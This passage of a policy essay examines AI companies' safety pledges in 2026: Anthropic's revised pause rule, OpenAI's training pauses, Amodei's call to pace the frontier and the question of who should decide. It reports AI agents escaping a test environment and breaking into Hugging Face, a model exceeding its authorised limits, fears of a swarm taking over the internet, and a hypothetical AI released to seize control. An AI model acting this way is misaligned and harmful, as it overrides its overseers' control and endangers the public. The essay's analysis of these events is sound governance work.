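*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, offers a more disturbing explanation. It claims that many influential people in AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AI systems could be much happier than people, and far more numerous, that total might be greatest in a world without humans. A person who believed this might accept a risk of human extinction to keep open the chance of a universe full of very happy AI systems.

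In the commentary's example, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep people in charge. Some employees think the vote will lock in human mistakes for ever, so they release an AI that shares their values and can take control.

The commentary's evidence is uneven. It cites Critch, who thinks roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity because machines would be morally better than people, and about one in twenty because machines would be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results. The commentary also lists friendships, marriages and a shared house that link Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation. These ties do not show that anybody would accept human extinction in exchange for happy machines, and the commentary acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

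Utilitarianism doesn't consistently favour the gamble either. A utilitarian who expects trillions of future human lives has an overwhelming reason to avoid extinction, and becomes a danger only if she thinks the AI lives that replaced them would be worth more. Bostrom, who compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, concludes that a high risk is acceptable even when counting only people alive today and no happy machines. Amodei's published reasons for building AI are curing diseases, reducing poverty and keeping authoritarian states from winning, which people with ordinary morals could accept.

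The commentary's remedy is harder to defend than its worry. It suggests that the government should block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, and that AI should follow "Eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This would replace one minority's philosophy with another's and exclude people for their beliefs. A director would have no more right to gamble with everyone's lives for the sake of her own children than for the sake of machines.

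### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous models, shows how the argument about rivals works in practice. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

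By the reasoning of the four-firm example, this rule makes sense for Anthropic considered alone. If Anthropic pauses while a rival is close behind, it removes only a little risk and loses its influence. But if all four firms adopted the rule, at least three would not have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead over all the others. If the leader did pause, the others would catch up until it no longer had a lead, and its duty to pause would lapse. The rule would therefore stop nobody in a close race, when people are most likely to cut corners.

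A promise to stop if the others stop can bind all four companies at once. Anthropic moved some way towards this in June by suggesting a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that a company never has to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse.

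How fair that criticism is depends on what the company does after making the offer. It is fair to a company that just waits, but less fair to one that pushes for the law or treaty that would make everybody accept.

### What happened when companies did slow down

OpenAI's decisions to pause training in 2026 are striking evidence against the argument that "someone else will build it". In July a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks in August, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). In September it again paused training of its most powerful models, until it could make a case that continuing was safe. It also shelved a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in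 internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI did this while Anthropic, its strongest competitor, was still releasing products, including a new model on 22 September and two more on 9 November. So a company can stop, at real cost, without waiting for everyone else. But OpenAI was responding to a failure that had already happened. It decided when to stop and will decide whether the case for starting again is good enough. Altman also wrote on 14 September that slowing down does not mean stopping.

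Two days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face would have been catastrophic if it had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The essay links to an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MIRI, more than a thousand AI company employees have called for a possible slowdown.

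Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

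On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

In November, Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, by at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

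Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original date and will not see when training starts. However, Anthropic also told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and listed such measures among the risks to its business. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay is less likely to be invented.

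The same doubt applies to the evaluators. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Who decides what happens next

Amodei told CNN that AI "belongs to all of us" and that he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling it (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*). The steps taken in 2026 have so far left nearly every decision with those companies.

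| Step in 2026 | What it changed | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic need not pause without a significant lead | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model | Training stopped and one model stayed unreleased | OpenAI |
| The employees' letter | Directors came under pressure from their own staff | The directors |
| The White House accord | Six companies made public promises | Each company, since nobody can enforce the promises |
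| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | One model will arrive later | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Nothing yet | Congress, and then a regulator |

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and thinks people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

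In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that the AI industry uses the prospect of extinction, which they regard as speculative, and a supposed race against China to set its own standards. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, which the British regulator also uses. Hubinger's estimate is roughly a hundred times that. Someone who takes the danger of extinction seriously has even more reason to want the standards set outside the industry.

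The proposed law would do some of this. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, Amodei wants companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block the training or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. These would be real powers, and voters could eventually remove the people who held them, at least in the United States. Mowshowitz supports much of this but asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough.

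On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Altman had earlier said he was terrified of a world where fear of AI becomes a reason to let only a small group have it. But a small group would set any limits on superintelligence unless the public did.

Neither company has offered people the option of refusing. Amodei rules out a pause in his essay. He writes that society must have a say in how the technology "is used", which is different from a say in whether anyone builds it. Under the law he proposes, a regulator could find a model unsafe but could not reject superintelligence on the grounds that the public did not want it.

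Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer in the world joined it. If Amodei says yes, rivals are the obstacle, and Anthropic should put its money and influence behind a pause that covers all of them. If he says no, Anthropic would go on building even if nobody else did, because it thinks the benefits are worth the danger. In that case, "someone else will build it" is not its main reason for building, and nobody has asked the people who would share the danger whether they agree.
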